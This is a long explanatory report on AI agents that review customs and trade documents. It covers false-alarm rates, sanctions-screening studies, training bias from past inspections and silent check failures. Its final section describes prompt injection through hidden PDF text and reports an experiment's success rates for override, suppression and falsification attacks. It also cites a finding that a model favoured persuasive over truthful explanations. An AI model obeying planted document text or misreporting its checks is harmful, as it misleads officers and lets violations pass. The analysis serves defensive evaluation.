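| 1% | 0.4% | 9,000 | 3,960 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 900 | 3,996 | 18% |

If 1% of declarations contain violations and the agent catches 90% of them, false alarms outnumber the real violations it catches once it flags more than about one in 110 lawful declarations. If only 0.1% contain violations, that threshold drops to about one in 1,100.

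The base rate also depends on the type of violation. Wrong HS codes are probably much more common than sanctioned buyers, so an agent that is usually right when it flags a code may be wrong almost every time it reports a sanctions match. Each extra check adds false alarms. If an agent runs five independent checks and each wrongly flags 1% of lawful files, it will flag nearly 5% of lawful files.

An agent with low precision can still be useful. At 15% precision, an officer who opens the flagged files finds a violation in about one of every six or seven, compared with one in 100 if the officer picks files at random. That is a good use of the officer's time if reading the file is enough to tell whether there is a violation. But if customs stops every flagged shipment, it delays 49,500 lawful shipments to catch 9,000 unlawful ones.

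### When the agent disagrees with the declared code

One simple way to check HS codes is to let the agent choose its own code and flag every declaration that differs. Suppose that 95% of declared codes are right and that the agent is right 60% of the time. The 60% is close to what the best systems scored at six digits on difficult products, while the 95% is only an assumption. Out of 100 declarations:

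- 95 have the right code. The agent agrees with 57 of them and wrongly flags 38.
- 5 have the wrong code. The agent finds the right code for 3 and flags them. It gets the other 2 wrong as well, but with a different wrong code, so it flags those too.

Out of every 100 declarations, the agent flags 43, but only five of those are real violations. It could also tell the importer the right code in only three of the 43.

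This calculation assumes that each declaration covers one product with one correct code, that the agent is as accurate on wrongly declared goods as on the rest, and that the agent never picks the same wrong code as the importer. The last two assumptions make the agent look better than it is. Goods that importers find hard to classify are probably hard for language models too, and both may choose the same wrong code. If their wrong codes always matched, the agent would flag 41 declarations, and only three of those would be real violations.

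The 60% figure is probably too low for routine goods. With 90% accuracy, the agent would flag 14.5% of declarations, and about a third of those flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the agent would need to be about 95% accurate, which is roughly as accurate as the importers it checks.

Accepting any declared code among the agent's top three would cut false flags from 38 to about 21 per 100 declarations, assuming the 78% top-three rate that Zhang and colleagues' workflow reached. The agent would also miss more violations.

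### The Federal Reserve study

The best-known evidence that language models can reduce false alarms comes from banking. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) compares language models with fuzzy matching, the conventional software that scores how similar two strings of characters are. Allen and Hatfield work at the Federal Reserve Board, which heads the US central bank, but the paper is preliminary and gives their own views.

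They took 260 names of organisations and 429 street addresses from the US Treasury's sanctions lists and compared each with four other strings:

- an identical one;
- a harmless variation, such as "Havin Bank Ltd" for "Havin Bank Limited";
- a similar string that should not match, such as "Haven Banking Co.";
- an unrelated one.

This produced 2,756 pairs, half of them true matches. GPT-4o wrote the harmless variations and the misleading ones, and the researchers reviewed them.

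Allen and Hatfield tested a large and a small model from each of the Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova families. Every model scored each pair from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted matches at thresholds of 80, 85, 90 and 95.

Averaged over these thresholds, the large models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method, and the small models produced 80% fewer. Both groups detected 11% more true matches. The comparison was reasonably fair to the older software because Allen and Hatfield first standardised abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "St". Without that step, and against the average of four simpler fuzzy methods, the gain in detection was 40%. Much of the models' apparent advantage therefore came from abbreviations that a short replacement list can handle.

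The paper gives these results as relative changes and charts, without stating the false-positive rates. A 92% reduction could take a rate from 50% to 4% or from 5% to 0.4%, which would affect precision very differently. The 5% and 0.4% in the first example are therefore not the study's rates.

Raising the threshold made the fuzzy methods more precise but sharply lowered their recall. It hardly changed the language models' results, because they gave most pairs a score near 0 or near 100. Allen and Hatfield count this as an advantage, since an operator can choose a high threshold without losing many matches. But if the models produce too many false alarms, raising the threshold won't remove many of them.

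The models were much slower than fuzzy matching. The large ones took about 180 seconds on average for 400 comparisons, which fuzzy matching finished in about seven milliseconds. At that rate, a large model would take about 75 minutes to compare one buyer with a list of 10,000 names, one at a time.

Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade, in which the model sees only the uncertain pairs:

1. If the two strings are identical, the software reports a match.
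2. If they differ, it calculates a fuzzy score. A score below 45 counts as no match and a score above 98 as a match.
3. The language model judges everything in between.

The cascade cut the large models' running time by 45%, to about 99 seconds, with almost no change in accuracy. With the fastest large model alone, it took 49 seconds. The researchers chose the limits of 45 and 98 from results they already had, so other names might need different limits. The cascade could save more time in real screening, where most names on a list look nothing like the buyer's.

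### How far does the study apply to trade documents?

These results apply only to screening parties, which is one step of the agent's work. They don't show that a language model would raise 92% fewer false alarms about HS codes, prices or origin.

Even for screening parties, the test left out much of what makes the work hard. Allen and Hatfield chose organisations and addresses from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and six countries in western Europe, partly because they could check the languages. They left out names of individuals because the lists contain so many phonetic transliterations. Yet Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common original languages on the US lists. Language models may also easily recognise the kinds of variation that another language model generates. No one in the test was trying to avoid detection, whereas a sanctioned company can trade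 under a new name that resembles nothing on the list.

The prompt also called for checking whether two names were the same, not whether they belonged to the same party. An unrelated company with exactly the same name as a sanctioned one would count as a match. In the pump example, the director who shares a name with a sanctioned person would get a perfect score, and the agent would need other facts to tell the two people apart.

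*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real records that could include birth dates, addresses and identity numbers as well as names. Analysts at OpenSanctions, which maintains a database of sanctioned and politically exposed people and companies, decided whether pairs of records described the same party. All the pairs that didn't match were difficult, since software had already picked them out as similar.

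By the study's figures, OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher wrongly matched about 62% of these difficult pairs, and GPT-4o only about 4%. This reduction of about 94% is close to the Federal Reserve result, and it comes from much more realistic data. However, GPT-4o didn't find more true matches. Its recall was 99.1%, compared with 99.4% for the rules, which OpenSanctions had set to catch nearly everything. The evidence that language models reduce false alarms in name screening is therefore stronger than the evidence that they find more true matches.

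A precision figure can be misleading without its base rate. In the same study, GPT-4o's precision was 98.8%, but 77% of the pairs in the data were true matches. If only one pair in 100 were a true match, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the formula above would give a precision of about 20%.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) is the closest test for individuals. It used 12,200 artificial customer records, 1,200 of them for people on the British or EU sanctions lists. Fuzzy matching raised the alerts, and three openly available models then decided which ones to pass to an investigator. A rule that compared dates of birth passed on 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 screened. The models passed on between 0.6 and 16.9, mainly because they could distinguish a different surname from a different spelling of the same one.

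The models raised fewer false alarms, but they also wrongly cleared between 1.5% and 2.2% of the listed people whom the matching had caught. The rule at first seemed about as bad, but Huyut traced all its misses to 21 customers with faulty birth dates in the test data. Without those customers, the rule missed nobody, while the models still missed about 2%.

Trade documents would make the task harder, because Huyut gave the models a date of birth for every customer, and an invoice doesn't give one for the seller's directors. Huyut's fuzzy matching found every listed person whose name appeared exactly as on the list, but only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic-origin names. In a cascade, the language model receives only the pairs with a high enough fuzzy score, so it can't correct misses that score too low.

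### Can customs records show how many flags are false?

An authority could measure its precision by recording what each flag led to. *Supply Chain Security* (2015), a report by the US congressional audit office (GAO), found that US Customs and Border Protection rated less than 1% of arriving maritime shipments as high-risk between 2009 and 2013, but lacked accurate data on what happened to those high-risk shipments. About 12 million maritime shipments arrived in 2013.

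CBP now publishes more about shipments it stops under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. This law presumes that goods linked to China's Xinjiang region, or to companies on a government list, were made with forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. No public source attributes decisions to stop these shipments to language-model agents, but the decisions show how difficult it is to count false alarms.

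A released shipment is not necessarily a false alarm. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing* reports that in roughly the law's first year, CBP stopped 4,269 shipments, released 1,608 and refused 679, with the rest still undecided. If every release counted as a false alarm, 70% of the decided cases would be false alarms. In fiscal year 2025, CBP released only about 6.5% of roughly 7,325 stopped shipments, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

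CBP's targeting probably didn't improve that much. Mondaq's *The Impacts of Forced Labor Prevention on US Trade Policy* also describes a fall in the release rate and says it isn't clear whether CBP has begun to demand stronger evidence. A release may mean that the law never applied to the goods or that the importer overcame the presumption. The published figures don't separate the two, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. A refusal is also weak evidence of a violation, because importers bear the burden of proof and can lose with lawful goods if their records are poor.

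CBP changed its dashboard in 2026 to count individual import transactions. Holland & Knight (2026) report 17,651 detained shipments from the start of fiscal year 2025 to April of fiscal year 2026, 10,959 of them denied entry. These figures can't safely be compared with counts made under the old method.

Release rates are therefore a poor substitute for precision. An authority that used them to train or judge a monitoring agent would be treating an importer's failure to produce documents as proof of a violation.

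### Who pays for a false alarm?

In the United States, the importer pays most of the direct costs of a customs examination, even if the goods turn out to be lawful. The federal regulation *Examination elsewhere than at place of arrival or public stores* (eCFR) makes no exception for false alarms. The importer must pay to prepare the goods for inspection and to close the packages afterwards, unless customs requires the inspection at its own public stores.

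Many examinations take place at privately run stations, which charge for their work. The *Centralized Examination Station Rate Schedule* (2025), a form for companies applying to run one, has separate entries for unloading and reloading, sorting, and storing refrigerated cargo.

Storage at the port can cost much more. Carriers and terminals charge for containers that stay there beyond a free period (demurrage) or come back late (detention). In 2022, a committee of American importers and exporters told the regulator, the Federal Maritime Commission, that government holds can last weeks or months in extreme cases and lead to millions of dollars in such charges. It recommended limiting storage charges during a hold to 25% of the normal rate. The Commission (2023) replied that it would consider the idea but had declined to adopt similar limits three years earlier.

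The Federal Maritime Commission's *Interpretive Rule on Demurrage and Detention Under the Shipping Act* (2020) records arguments over who should pay for storage while goods are held for inspection, and these also apply to false alarms. Carriers and terminals said that importers should pay because only importers have any control over whether an inspection happens, and because free storage would make them careless with paperwork. Importers replied that the charges exist to make them collect their goods quickly, which they can't do during a hold. The carriers' and terminals' argument is reasonable when the paperwork is wrong, but an importer with correct papers can't prevent an AI agent from misreading them.

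The Federal Maritime Commission largely accepted the importers' reasoning but didn't ban the charges, and it judges case by case whether they are reasonable. According to the Commission, a federal appeals court confirmed in 2026 that a carrier defending such fees as compensation for its costs must provide evidence of those costs. That dispute didn't involve a customs hold. An importer can therefore challenge a charge, but doing so takes time and money.

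One commenter on the 2020 rule proposed paying for inspections through a small fee on every container, since all of society benefits from them. The fee would be a good way to pay for false alarms, because it would spread the cost of the agent's mistakes instead of leaving it with whoever was wrongly flagged.

Delays also cause losses that don't appear on a customs bill. In FreightWaves' *Wrestling with demurrage fees from government cargo inspections*, the head of an association of agricultural exporters listed missed deliveries, rejected orders and damaged reputations. He was arguing for lower fees and gave no figures, but the losses he described are plausible, especially for food. An importer can also lose the goods altogether, as with the stuck UPS packages.

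Small traders are likely to suffer most, because many of these costs don't depend on the value of the goods. Flexport's *Who pays for Customs exams*, which sets out the freight company's billing terms, lists individual charges from $80 to $1,000. An examination that led to $900 in charges would cost the Ohio company about 1% of the value of its $74,400 pump order, but it would cost a shop 45% of the value of a $2,000 order. Small importers often share a container, and Flexport divides the cost of an examination among everyone with cargo in it, so one false flag can cost money to several businesses that the agent never flagged. Flexport's terms don't show how many small firms bear these costs.

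Banks and other private companies mainly lose staff time to reviewing false alarms, and they may find it cheaper to refuse a customer than to investigate. None of the screening studies measures how many lawful customers lose business this way. Huyut notes that from July 2027, EU rules will require meaningful human intervention when an automated system leads a firm to refuse a customer.

OpenSanctions argues in *How LLMs are changing screening* that false positives are much less of a burden if no human has to read them. It has one model propose whether two records match and a second look for reasons to distrust that proposal, and people decide when the two disagree. If models like these correctly dismiss a false match within seconds, the trader may never notice it. But this requires letting the models clear people without human review, which is how Huyut's models let some listed people through.

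People with common names can face the same false alarm repeatedly. Smith and colleagues describe two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1, although they had different fathers and national identity numbers. A trader of the same name who was on no list could match them just as closely, and his invoices would not include his father's name or his national identity number.

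An average false-positive rate doesn't show how false flags are distributed among companies. In the example with one million declarations, a rate of 0.4% meant 3,960 false flags. These could be spread over thousands of companies, each delayed only occasionally. Or they could all fall on 99 companies that each file 40 declarations a year and have every one flagged because a director's name resembles one on the sanctions list. An operator can prevent many of the repeated flags by recording why a person cleared the first one and reusing that decision until the company's details or the sanctions list change.

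## What do the agents miss, and how could anyone measure it?

No published study appears to give a miss rate for a monitoring agent working on real customs files, and an operator can't calculate one from its own records. An operator usually learns of a false alarm when someone examines the shipment and finds nothing wrong. But when an agent clears a violation, the goods leave the port and the shipment is recorded as lawful. Counting these misses requires inspecting shipments that nobody suspects.

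### Few shipments are ever inspected

Customs authorities physically inspect only a small share of the goods they clear. *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) cites inspection rates for 90 countries, of which about 40% physically inspect less than 5% of transactions and about 60% inspect less than 10%.

Researchers call this gap the selective-labels problem. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) describe how past decisions hide the true outcomes of some cases. For example, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have offended if released.

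Evidence on misses from other kinds of fraud may not carry over to customs. In the fraud detection that *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) examines, cases that the system lets through eventually prove fraudulent or legitimate, while the truth about blocked cases stays hidden. Customs officers learn the truth about flagged shipments by examining them, but violations in the other shipments stay hidden because undervalued goods have no victim who would report them, as a cardholder reports a fraudulent charge.

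Singh and colleagues tested how much the lack of inspections matters. They took about two million records from a country where officers had inspected everything, and trained older fraud-detection models on random samples of them. The models did about equally well with inspection results for more than 30% of the records, but much worse below that level, where most countries are. Real inspections also don't cover a random sample of trade, so inspection results are both scarce and unrepresentative.

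### How past inspections steer later ones

Suppose customs receives 2,000 declarations a week, 1,000 on each of two routes, and can inspect 100. On both routes, 5% of declarations contain a violation, but officers have always concentrated on route A.

1. Officers inspect 100 shipments on route A and find about five violations.
2. They clear everything else. The records now show five violations on route A and none on route B, although 50 arrived on each.
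3. An engineer trains a model on these records and counts every uninspected shipment as lawful. The model learns that violations come by route A.
4. The model picks next week's 100 inspections, all on route A, and officers again find about five violations.

After a year, the records contain about 260 violations, all on route A. About 2,600 violations have come in by route B unrecorded. If smugglers doubled their traffic on route B, the records would not change.

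Leaving the uninspected shipments out of the training data doesn't solve this, because the model then has no data on route B and has to extrapolate from route A. Statistical corrections also have limits. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers cases where the person who made the past decisions knew something that isn't in the data. For example, an officer may have picked a truck because the driver seemed nervous. In such cases, the data give only a range of possible values for some measures of performance, however many records there are.

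The inspection results may also be uneven. *Beyond Ads* (2021) warns that an algorithm trained on them may send more inspections to where inspectors are strictest. Missing and duplicated records make this worse. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CTPAT Enforcement Needs Improvement, Report Finds* summarises a GAO audit of an American programme for trusted traders. As many as 18% of the enforcement records appeared to be duplicates, and CBP had carried out the required analysis after less than 2% of security incidents involving members. CBP did not investigate one member after a drug seizure in 2021, and investigators linked that member to dozens more incidents before CBP suspended it two years later. A model trained on records from those two years would have rated that member as low-risk.

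A language-model agent can pick up the same bias without training on customs data, because operators may put past cases in its instructions, let it search them, or use them to set how readily it flags shipments. The agent also has general knowledge, so it might flag route B for a good reason missing from the records. But if the operator tests it against those records, every correct flag on route B will count as a false alarm, and tuning will train the agent to stop raising them.

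In a simulated fraud task, a current model readily adopted such records. The task comes from *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with company data. The agent had to find the thieves among 308 couriers whom a delivery company's risk software had warned. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra treated the company's earlier decisions about other couriers as the truth and trained several models on them. Given one courier labelled a thief and one labelled honest, it ranked the labelled thief higher about 93% of the time. This high score measured agreement with the old decisions, which were reliable in only one direction, and the company's database held better evidence elsewhere.

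The instructions had recommended those decisions as a guide, so this doesn't show that the model would have chosen them unprompted. Astra also described them in its note as proxies, not proof of intent. The case comes from delivery fraud, but a customs manager could easily give an agent the same advice.

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Risk Management of Korea Customs Service*, Jeong (2025) explains that South Korea's customs service trains its models on cargo that officers inspected and feeds the results back into the models, while low-risk import declarations clear automatically. The service also selects some shipments at random, which could help break this loop. Jeong doesn't say how many it selects, or how often those inspections find a violation that the models had rated as low-risk.

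### Mixing targeted and random inspections

The main customs research on this problem comes from Korean institutes working with data from African countries. It dates from 2020 and 2021 and tests older machine-learning models, so it is useful mainly for understanding the loop.

The group had built a model called DATE, which ranks declarations by how likely they are to be fraudulent. Asia Business Daily's *AI to Detect Customs Deception Introduced* reported that in a pilot at two Nigerian ports, DATE detected fraud about 40 times more efficiently than full inspection. DATE seems to make much better use of officers' time, but the figure doesn't measure how much fraud was in the shipments they no longer opened. The researchers also found during live trials that changes in trade could ruin the model's performance.

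In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (2020), Kim, Mai and colleagues then simulated several years of inspections in three countries. Officers there had inspected nearly every import, so the researchers knew the results even for shipments the model would have let through. The simulation started with one month of records and reduced the inspection rate from 100% to 10% over several weeks. Each week, DATE chose shipments to inspect, received the results for only those shipments, and was retrained.

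The researchers compared inspecting only DATE's top suspects with choosing a tenth of the inspections at random. The table shows the extra duty each method collected as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections.

| Country | All targeted | 90% targeted, 10% random |
|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% |

In country T, the random inspections more than tripled the revenue. They covered only about 1% of all imports, so they can't have found that much fraud by themselves. Most of the gain came from what the model learned from them. For example, the countries that supplied one type of clothing changed almost completely between 2015 and 2017, and a model used to inspect only familiar kinds of suspicious imports had little chance of detecting the change. More elaborate ways of choosing the exploratory inspections raised the share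 only slightly in country T, from 56.7% to 57.7% at best.

*Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) added a fourth country and varied the share of inspections that were exploratory from none to all. The best share was 10% in country T, 20% in C, and zero in M and N. With a different model from DATE, purely targeted inspection in country T found 9.6% as many frauds in the last six months as a perfect selection would have. Purely random inspection found 10%, and the best mix found 44.7%.

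In country T, targeting alone collected only 1.1% of the possible revenue from fraud by new importers, while a method that adjusted the exploratory share to changes in the data collected 13.2%. The gap was much smaller in country C after 2018, where targeting alone collected 34.6% and the adjusting method 39.5%. In country M, where the old patterns still held, the adjusting method collected 56% of the possible revenue, compared with 62% for targeting alone. Exploration therefore gives up some revenue when patterns hold in order to lose less when they change, and an authority can't know in advance which will happen.

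These simulations treat the officers' findings as the truth. If officers opened a shipment and overlooked a fraud, the simulations count that shipment as lawful, which makes every strategy look better than it is.

Later work on insurance claims supports the general point. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that always investigating the claims most likely to be fraudulent can leave a model with errors that more investigations don't correct. It proposes selecting claims at random, with more suspicious claims more likely to be chosen. No one seems to have run similar tests yet on language-model agents that choose customs inspections. *SAGE* (2026), which introduces a language-model agent for general fraud detection, argues that earlier agents weren't designed for fraud.

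### When the rules and the frauds change

Trade can change faster than the records an agent relies on, a problem researchers call drift. Changes in the law are the simplest case. Before the United States ended its de minimis exemption, an agent could correctly let in most $600 packages without duty. If its instructions still contained examples from that time, it would have kept letting them in duty-free after the exemption ended. Similarly, if a government sanctions a company on Monday, an agent that searches the previous Friday's copy of the sanctions list will miss it.

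An operator can fix these errors by connecting the agent to current tariffs and lists. Keeping up with how traders respond is harder. CBP had collected more than $136 billion in duties, taxes and fees by the end of June 2025, with three months of the fiscal year left, according to the law firm Wiley's *US Customs and Border Protection Ramping Up as Trade Enforcement Pressures Mount*. It collected about $88 billion in the whole previous fiscal year. Higher duties make false declarations more profitable, sometimes for goods that weren't worth lying about before. Lawful trade also moves to new routes, so an agent that treats every new route as suspicious will raise many false alarms.

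Closing one loophole can also shift fraud to another. *Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (2025) argues that mandatory weighing of containers stopped traders in plastic scrap from declaring false weights, so they began to declare false product codes instead. Malaysia taxes plastic waste at a combined 34% and new plastic at about 8% to 11%. This difference gives traders a clear motive to declare scrap as new plastic, but it doesn't prove that the same traders switched from false weights to false codes. An agent given only examples of weight fraud would find that the weights match and clear the scrap.

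But old checks still matter. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that fraudsters sometimes retry old methods to see whether the system still catches them. An operator who replaces all of last year's examples with new ones may let those methods work again.

Kim (2025) reported that a Korean system for express parcels and mail was due to start in January 2026. The system is meant to learn new risks automatically, but whether it can depends on which parcels officers open. If they open only those it already flags as suspicious, it may update every day and still not learn about a new fraud.

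### When "nothing found" means that nothing was checked

An agent can also miss a violation because part of its work failed without anyone noticing. In the pump example, any of these failures could end with the sentence "No sanctions or export-control concerns found":

- The software cut off the end of a long packing list, including the line about the lining.
- The company registry didn't respond, and the search tool returned an empty list.
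- The agent searched a sanctions list that was a month old.

A person reading the result of an incomplete check can't tell it from the result of a complete one. The agent's written explanation may not help. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) found that a model could favour persuasive reasons over truthful ones when its training rewarded persuasion and didn't penalise made-up claims. The finding is about card payments, not customs documents, but it is a good reason not to accept an agent's explanation as proof that it ran a search.

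Ordinary software at CBP may have failed silently. Goods may cross the United States "in bond", without duty, on their way to another port or country. They normally have to arrive within 30 days, and CBP relies on an automated report to list the overdue ones. If goods disappear on the way, someone may have sold them in the United States without paying duty.

According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *CBP Needs to Improve its Accountability of Merchandise Transported In-Bond* (2026), when auditors asked in September 2022 how the report on overdue shipments worked, CBP staff discovered that it relied on an irrelevant date, and they changed its logic. For fiscal year 2020, the old version had listed 516,080 shipments overdue to arrive, while the new version listed none. The old figure may have been far too high, but the auditors also doubted the zero, and the data were too unreliable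 for them to establish the true number.

A zero like this is dangerous because people can mistake it for good news. CBP's estimate of lost revenue couldn't have exposed the mistake because it uses a sample of goods that formally entered the country, which excludes goods that disappear on the way.

No public figure seems to exist for how often language-model agents skip pages or lose searches when they review trade files, so the rates in this example are hypothetical. If an agent catches 90% of violations when every step works, but in 5% of files it loses the page or search result that would have revealed the violation, its recall is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. A test on short, complete files would still show 90%.

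Operators can prevent some of these misses with conventional software. It can record whether each search ran, how many pages the agent received and how old the sanctions list was. It can also stop the agent from clearing a file if a required check failed. The software won't help when the model receives a page but overlooks the important line.

### Inspecting a random sample of cleared shipments

The most direct way to measure misses is to inspect the shipments behind a random sample of cleared declarations. GAO, the U.S. government's audit agency, raised the problem of undetected violations long before language models existed. Its *Customs Automation* (1992) found that the customs service had no assurance that its software for selecting entry documents worked as intended. Two years later, its *Financial Management* found that the service couldn't measure overall compliance and recommended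 inspecting cargo from low-risk carriers as well as high-risk ones.

Suppose that inspectors choose 3,000 cleared declarations at random and find no violations. If p is the share of cleared declarations that contain a violation, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

The miss share could therefore still be as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 misses in a million cleared declarations. There may be far fewer, or none, but the sample can't show that. Dividing three by the number of clean inspections is a quick way to get nearly the same upper limit.

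| Inspections without a violation | Upper bound on the miss share | Possible misses per million cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

When violations are rare, finding none in 3,000 inspections of cleared files is weak evidence that an agent catches them. If 0.1% of a million declarations contain a violation, an agent that cleared every file without reading it would miss all 1,000 violations, but a random sample of 3,000 files would still have about a 5% chance of containing none of them.

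The sample is more informative when violations are common. In the earlier example with a 1% base rate, the agent caught 9,000 violations and missed 1,000 among 941,500 cleared declarations. A random sample of 3,000 cleared declarations would contain about three of these misses. From three misses, an operator could estimate recall at about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 77% to 98%.

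These calculations assume that an inspection always reveals a violation. If inspectors recognise only half of the violations, the bound from 3,000 clean inspections doubles to 0.2%. Opening a crate may show that the pumps inside are lined, but not that someone forged their proof of origin.

The sample also has to include enough of each kind of declaration the operator wants to know about. If 1% of cleared declarations involve controlled goods, a sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them. Even if all 30 inspections are clean, the miss share for those goods could still be nearly 10%, so an authority that cares about them should sample them separately. Because of drift, a clean sample from last year is weak evidence about this year.

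### What random inspections cost

At an assumed $500 per examination, which is within the range of the charges described earlier, a sample of 3,000 would cost $1.5 million. Public funding would be fairer than billing importers, which would be hard to justify because almost everyone in a random sample is innocent and the purpose of the inspections is to test the government's software.

The inspections also take officers away from shipments they have reason to suspect. For most of the sample, an authority can save time by having experts recheck only the documents. This would reveal many wrong HS codes and pages the agents didn't read, but not undeclared goods in a container.

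Random agricultural inspections at American ports give an idea of the effort. APHIS, the agency that protects American farming from pests and diseases, describes them in its *AQIM Program Fiscal Year Summary Report*. Eight ports each inspect two randomly chosen containers of perishable sea cargo a week, or about 830 a year in total. At that rate, inspecting 3,000 containers would take more than three and a half years.

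In fiscal year 2025, about 3% of those sea shipments and 7% of perishable air shipments needed treatment, destruction, return or some other remedy. A few hundred inspections are enough to measure rates that high. Sanctions violations are probably much rarer, so the same number of inspections would usually find none.

APHIS also has a rule to keep the sample random. If inspectors select a container to check its wooden packaging and find no wood, they must record a negative result and may not replace the container with another. Customs officers would need the same rule, because it is tempting to swap an ordinary-looking shipment for a suspicious one.

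### Testing with planted violations

A cheaper method is to seed test documents with violations and count how many the agent catches. An operator can run thousands of these tests without delaying a shipment. The operator can also test for silent failure by removing a page, disconnecting the registry or loading an old sanctions list, then checking whether the agent reports the problem.

Test results depend on which violations the testers think to simulate. *Scrutinizing Shipment Records To Thwart Illegal Timber Trade* (2022) used shipment records with no labeled violations, so it tested its model by randomly changing one category and one number in ordinary records and checking whether the model flagged them. This measures how well the model detects odd combinations. Timber smugglers try to avoid those, so the score may be a poor measure of how well the model detects real smuggling.

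An agent can therefore score high on seeded documents and still have low overall recall. Suppose that it catches 95% of violations of the seeded types, but these types make up only 60% of real violations. If it catches 20% of the rest, its true recall is 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 20%, or 65%. The seeded test can't measure the 40% share or the 20% catch rate, because both concern violations that the test leaves out.

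Random inspections can find some of those missing types, and the operator can then add them to the test. Until then, the operator should report the seeded score with a list of the violations it covers, because an agent that catches 95% of altered weights and prices may never have been tested on a false origin.

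## Can text hidden in a document give the agent orders?

Yes, it can, at least in tests. Security researchers use the term prompt injection when a model treats text in a document as an instruction, although the text comes from the party under review. In an experiment at Purdue University, language models followed planted text in 65.1% of 3,000 trials, and in 59.0% of the trials on shipping manifests. The most resistant model followed the planted text about one time in ten, and the least resistant about nine times in ten.

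### Why a model can take orders from a document

Well-designed conventional software keeps commands separate from data. If an exporter types a command into the product description field, the software just stores it as an odd description. A language model receives the operator's task ("compare this invoice with the packing list") and the invoice as one stream of text. It bases its answer on the whole stream, so a sentence in the invoice can affect the answer in the same way as a sentence from the operator.

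Developers mark where the operator's part of the prompt ends and train models to give that part priority. This makes prompt injection less likely to work, but the model has only learned a tendency, which can fail. Mondaq's *AI Prompt Injections*, a legal briefing for employers, explains that models can't reliably tell a developer's trusted instructions from a document's content.

Hidden orders are hard to guard against partly because honest documents contain instructions too. An invoice may include a note that it replaces an earlier one and that the reader should disregard the old price. An agent that skipped this note would use the wrong price, so it can't ignore everything that reads like an instruction. It has to judge which instructions are legitimate from text that the sender controls.

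The sender of a customs document often gains from a wrong answer, because sellers and exporters want the agent to clear their goods. The agent in the pump example also read the seller's website, so someone could plant text there as well as in the file. The importer may not know about the planted text. If the Vietnamese seller had put some in its invoice, the Ohio company would have passed the invoice to its broker in good faith.

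### How a person and a program can read different things in one PDF

A PDF usually stores the characters on a page together with their font, size, colour and position. A viewer uses all of this to draw the page a person reads. A text extractor, the program that prepares PDFs for many language models, copies the characters and may discard the rest. White letters on a white page, or letters too small to notice, can therefore reach the model without an officer seeing them. Conversely, an extractor that copies only stored characters will miss a stamp that an officer can read on a scanned certificate, because the stamp is part of an image.

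Hiding text to influence software is much older than language models. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, traces it to website owners who used white-on-white text to influence search engines. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, warned that when courts use AI to summarise filings, invisible instructions could bias a summary or "skew a compliance check" (quoted in Masnick and Moody, *prompt injection*).

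Hiding the text matters only if a person is going to look at the document. When an agent clears a file that no person opens, the planted text could be in ordinary black type on the first page.

### The Purdue experiment

The published test closest to customs work appears in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026). Five language models turned source documents into structured records in six industrial tasks. The customs task was to extract HS codes and flags for restricted substances from shipping manifests. The others covered product records, chemical safety sheets, maintenance orders, suppliers' offers and quality-control reports.

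The researchers planted text with one of five aims, either at a random place in the document or at the end of the prompt. A trader controls only the document, so the results for text planted there are the relevant ones for customs. That text succeeded in 57.0% of trials, compared with 73.2% for text at the end of the prompt.

The table shows the range of success rates across the six tasks, averaged over all models, and the rate for Claude, the most resistant model.

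| Aim of the planted text | Range across the six tasks | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Override: replace part of the operator's instructions | 36–58% | 0% |
| Suppress: leave out information that belongs in the record | 27–78% | 5% |
| Falsify: replace a true fact with a false one | 74–97% | 45% |
| Break the schema: change the required format | 61–71% | 1% |
| Exfiltrate: reveal information that should stay private | 61–71% | 2% |

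Customs had the lowest average success rate of the six tasks, at 59.0%. Product records and quality-control reports had the highest, at 70.4%. The models differed far more than the tasks:

- Claude: 10.7%
- GPT-4o: 55.8%
- Mistral-7B: 83.8%
- Llama-3.1-8B: 85.5%
- Qwen2.5-7B: 89.7%

Falsification worked much better than an open override. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in every trial, while overrides succeeded in 30%. By the published rates, falsification accounted for about 54 of the 64 successful attacks on Claude. Without falsification, about 2% of the attacks on Claude succeeded.

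Watson and colleagues suggest that an override is an open instruction to the model to abandon its task, whereas a falsification looks like an ordinary correction. This seems right, and it is a problem for customs because traders routinely send amended invoices and corrected packing lists.

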